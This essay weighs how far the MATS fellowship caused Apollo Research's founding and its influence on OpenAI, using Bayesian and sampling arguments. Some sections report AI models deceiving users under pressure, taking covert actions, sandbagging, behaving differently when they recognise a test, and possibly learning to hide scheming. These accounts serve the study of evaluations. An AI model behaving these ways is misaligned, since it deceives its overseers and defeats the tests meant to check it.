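Marius Hobbhahn was one of 58 fellows in his MATS cohort, and his mentor was Evan Hubinger of Anthropic. Apollo Research (2023) announced its founding on May 29, 2023. In a statement on the MATS website (*Marius Hobbhahn*), he says that Apollo "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS". He explains that founders need to know and trust each other, and that the program let people get to know one another and follow each other's research before they committed to anything.

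Hobbhahn's account is better evidence than ordinary praise because it describes a mechanism that somebody could check. It is still one man's judgment, even though it appears in several places. He was also the alum who credited the program in the MATS survey with Apollo's existence, and MATS quotes him to recruit applicants. He now mentors for MATS, so he isn't neutral.

The main rival explanation is that Hobbhahn would probably have done something like this without MATS. In July 2022, before he joined the program, he received $30,103 for nine months of independent safety research alongside his PhD. The safety research he was already publishing had impressed the funder. ARM Fund's *Marius Hobbhahn* lists the founding of Apollo among the outcomes of that grant, so at least two organizations present Apollo as a result of their support.

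Apollo also needed money. Good Ventures' *Apollo Research* records a startup grant of $1,535,480 in June 2023, which Open Philanthropy had recommended. Apollo had estimated that it was about $1.4 million short for its first year. The grant came after the announcement, so it explains Apollo's growth better than its founding. All three supporters may be right that Apollo needed their help, just as two programs can both truthfully claim the same alum.

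MATS probably helped Apollo start, and perhaps start sooner. The evidence is too weak to show that Apollo would never have existed without MATS, because Hobbhahn already had the interest and the research record, and might have met suitable co-founders elsewhere. Jesse Hoogland, who was in Hobbhahn's MATS cohort and founded a research group called Timaeus, thinks something like Timaeus's research agenda would probably have come about anyway, but more than a year later.

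### From Apollo's tests to a study with OpenAI

The next link, from Apollo's founding to its tests, has the strongest support. For the British government's AI summit in 2023, Apollo built a demonstration in which a language model under pressure deceived the person it was working for. The BBC and Bloomberg reported on it, according to Apollo Research (2024). In 2024 Apollo showed that several leading models were capable of scheming in controlled settings, according to Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026). Foresight Institute's biography *Marius Hobbhahn* says that Apollo's evaluations appear in the system cards for OpenAI's o1, o3, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and for several of Anthropic's models. Anyone can check that claim against the cards.

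It is less clear whether someone else would have built similar tests. The developer in the Future of Life Institute's survey listed only Apollo for scheming, which suggests that Apollo wasn't duplicating another tester's work in 2025. But METR or a lab's own staff could have built such tests if Apollo hadn't. Hobbhahn's published research from MATS was on how models work internally, so the program may have helped him find colleagues for Apollo more than it gave him the idea for these tests.

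In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo published their joint study of "covert actions", in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters for its task. They trained versions of two OpenAI models to read a short set of rules against deception and reason about them before acting. To see whether the training carried over to new situations, they used tests that other researchers had built separately from the training tasks.

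Covert actions became much rarer, though some serious failures remained. The models also got better at recognizing when they were being tested, which could explain part of the improvement. The researchers checked this by editing the models' written reasoning. Covert actions increased when they removed remarks about being tested and decreased when they added them.

OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes what each organization contributed, which is rare in announcements of this kind. OpenAI did most of the training and supplied the infrastructure. Apollo led the evaluations and analysis and built training environments. Throughout the project, OpenAI gave Apollo limited access to the model reasoning it normally hides from users.

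These details suggest that Apollo's role was more than a formality. OpenAI might still have done a similar study alone, since it had been working on scheming for some time. The people who planned the project would be the ones to ask how much later or worse that study would have been. The announcement describes the work by organization, not by individual, so it doesn't show what Hobbhahn himself contributed.

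### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's announcement mentions a change to the Preparedness Framework, its policy for assessing dangerous capabilities. In April 2025, the company added research categories for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test, and for undermining safeguards. The study came out five months later, so its publication can't have caused the change, although its early results or Apollo's 2024 tests might have contributed. OpenAI had published some of Apollo's findings with o1, so its staff knew about them before they revised the policy. OpenAI describes the new categories as a way to put its own work on scheming into practice, but that doesn't show whether Apollo influenced them a lot or hardly at all.

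Staff moves complicate this further. A 2023 hiring notice by Apollo Research names Mikita Balesni as one of two people leading its evaluations. He appears to be the same Mikita Balesni who later worked at OpenAI and was among the three safety researchers it dismissed in 2026. He could have brought Apollo's ideas to the new categories as an OpenAI employee only if he joined before April 2025, so his start date would help to settle the matter.

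The study's effect on OpenAI's testing is easier to establish. OpenAI reported updated results for GPT-5 in that model's system card, and it included the project's scheming tests in a pilot where labs evaluated each other's models. It also renewed the partnership with Apollo and said it was expanding its own team. These steps show that the joint work changed what OpenAI measures. The announcement doesn't mention OpenAI delaying a release because of the tests or using the new training on a model it sells.

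A larger change followed on November 16, 2026, when OpenAI announced that four outside organizations would assess its safety work from inside the company. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that Apollo will send six people for four months, and that the pilot builds on Apollo's earlier work with OpenAI.

The earlier collaboration probably explains why OpenAI chose Apollo, but other events better explain why it opened the program. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Sam Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" on September 12, after the Hugging Face break-in had alarmed the field and Anthropic had made a similar pledge. OpenAI linked the program to its commitments under the White House accord that several AI companies signed that month. Apollo Research's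 *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) came out on September 29, too late to have prompted Altman's promise, although Apollo may have made the same case in private.

The promise has also shrunk. The assessors can't read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee the company hasn't approved in advance. OpenAI says it expects to deepen these relationships and that assessors can ask to speak to other staff. But an evaluator who counted OpenAI's embedded assessors as a success would have to specify which version of the promise she meant.

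The pilot may leave a better record than the 2025 study did. Apollo plans to publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavorable, and Apollo may explain how any cuts affect its conclusions. Employees might tell Apollo why a decision was made, but it can't publish what they say in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it another way. Transluce, another of the four, hopes to do a second assessment in early 2027 with information on how test results inform releases, which would fill the largest gap in the public evidence.

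The account of Hobbhahn's career as a whole is less certain than any one of its four links. If each link had a 70 percent chance of holding, assuming the previous ones hold, the whole chain would have only a 24 percent chance (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). The links aren't equally strong, though. Apollo almost certainly built its tests, but it is much less certain that a released model is safer because Hobbhahn did MATS.

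### Testing one account

Evidence for a story is easy to find after deciding that it's true, so it's better to write down, before looking, what to expect if the story is true and what to expect if it's false. Hobbhahn's claim that MATS made Apollo possible by bringing its founders together can be tested this way.

| Where to look | If the account is true | If it is false |
|---|---|---|
| How the founders met | Most met or first worked together through MATS | They already worked together, or met elsewhere |
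| Plans from before the program | None, or a plan that stalled for lack of co-founders | A proposal that already names the same people |
| Separate interviews with early staff | They bring up MATS without a prompt | They credit another group, an office or an old friendship |
| Similar researchers who didn't do MATS | Few started organizations | About as many did |

A researcher could do some of this tracing in an afternoon by checking the MATS cohort lists for the five colleagues of Hobbhahn named in the 2023 hiring notice. His explanation would be hard to defend if none of them had any connection to the program, and more believable if all five did, though they might still have met some other way.

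Evidence counts for more when it would be surprising if the account were false. The odds form of Bayes' rule makes this exact:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the account is true ÷ chance if it is false)

Suppose a skeptic thinks the account is 50 percent likely to be true. Hobbhahn's public thanks might be 90 percent likely if it's true and still 60 percent likely if it's false, because successful alumni often thank their programs. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, so his thanks raise the skeptic's confidence only to 60 percent.

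A dated proposal from before MATS that already named the same founders would be more informative. The chance of finding one might be 5 percent if the account is true and 40 percent if it is false, so finding one would cut her confidence from 60 to about 16 percent. A thorough search that found nothing would raise it to about 70 percent. These probabilities are invented, and two evaluators might choose different ones. But if they write them down before searching, neither can later dismiss an inconvenient document as irrelevant.

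The same approach would work for the change to OpenAI's policy. If Apollo prompted it, an early draft might lack the new categories, and a later one might add them soon after a meeting about Apollo's results. If drafts already contained the categories before anyone at OpenAI had seen those results, the results can't have prompted the change. Outsiders don't have the drafts, so for now they would need OpenAI's help to run this test. The lack of a public draft is very weak evidence either way, because OpenAI wouldn't normally publish one.

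### Averages and chosen stories

MATS includes Hobbhahn's endorsement in the same recruitment notice as its total of 446 fellows. His career may be the most influential of any fellow's, which makes it useful for recruitment but unlikely to represent what the other 445 have done. It's also easy to trace because he runs an organization that publishes its work. An equally influential alum inside a lab might leave no public record.

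The average number of citations per paper noticeably overstates the attention a typical MATS paper gets. MATS says its fellows have co-authored more than 150 papers with over 7,400 citations, or roughly 49 per paper. It also reports an h-index of 37, which means that 37 of the papers have at least 37 citations each and the rest have no more than 37. At least 113 of the 150 papers therefore fall below the average. Influence on decisions may be even more uneven than citations.

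Suppose one alum in 200 has an impact of 1,000 units and everyone else has an impact of 1. The true average is about 6. In a cohort of 60, there is a 74 percent chance that nobody is exceptional, and the average is then 1. If one person is exceptional, the average is about 18. No cohort would have an average near 6, and a donor who compared two cohorts would mostly be comparing luck. Tracing 60 randomly chosen careers has the same flaw, since it would miss the people who matter most about three times out of four.

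Evaluators can partly solve this by combining the two approaches. For a program like MATS, they could ask people across the field to name the alumni who had made the biggest difference, for better or worse. If people named 46, evaluators could trace all of them, plus a random 40 of the remaining 400, and count each of those 40 ten times. The estimate would still be unreliable if one of the 40 had an unusually large effect, but colleagues would probably have named most such people already.

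The words "for better or worse" matter a great deal in that design. If one alum in 200 also does 1,000 units of harm, for example by helping a lab skip a precaution, the average falls from 6 to about 1. A program that collects only success stories would miss this, and its alumni have little reason to report harm they caused and may not know about it.

MATS asked its alumni whether the program had hurt any of the outcomes they reported and, to its credit, published the answers. One said they would otherwise have spent more time learning to code, and another said their relations with a PhD supervisor had become slightly strained. In reply to a different question, an alum who had been applying for safety jobs for years said they had begun to doubt that they would make a difference and found life on short-term grants too stressful. These reports are useful, but the question about harm covered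 only alumni's own careers, so the answers wouldn't reveal an evaluator who missed a dangerous ability or a founder whose organization wasted two years of other people's work.

Even Apollo's apparent success could turn out to be harmful. OpenAI warns that training a model not to scheme may only teach it to hide its scheming better, and that the two results look the same from outside. A good score on the joint tests would then give OpenAI false confidence. Apollo could also find it harder to criticize a lab it depends on for access. In January 2026, Apollo became a public benefit corporation with a separate team to build AI safety products, so it now has a commercial reputation to protect (Apollo Research, 2026).

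An evaluator tracing the pilot inside OpenAI should therefore decide now what would count as damage. She might look for a dangerous behavior that the assessors had the access to find but missed, or an executive citing their work to defend a release that their reports don't support. She should search for these as hard as for a delayed launch.
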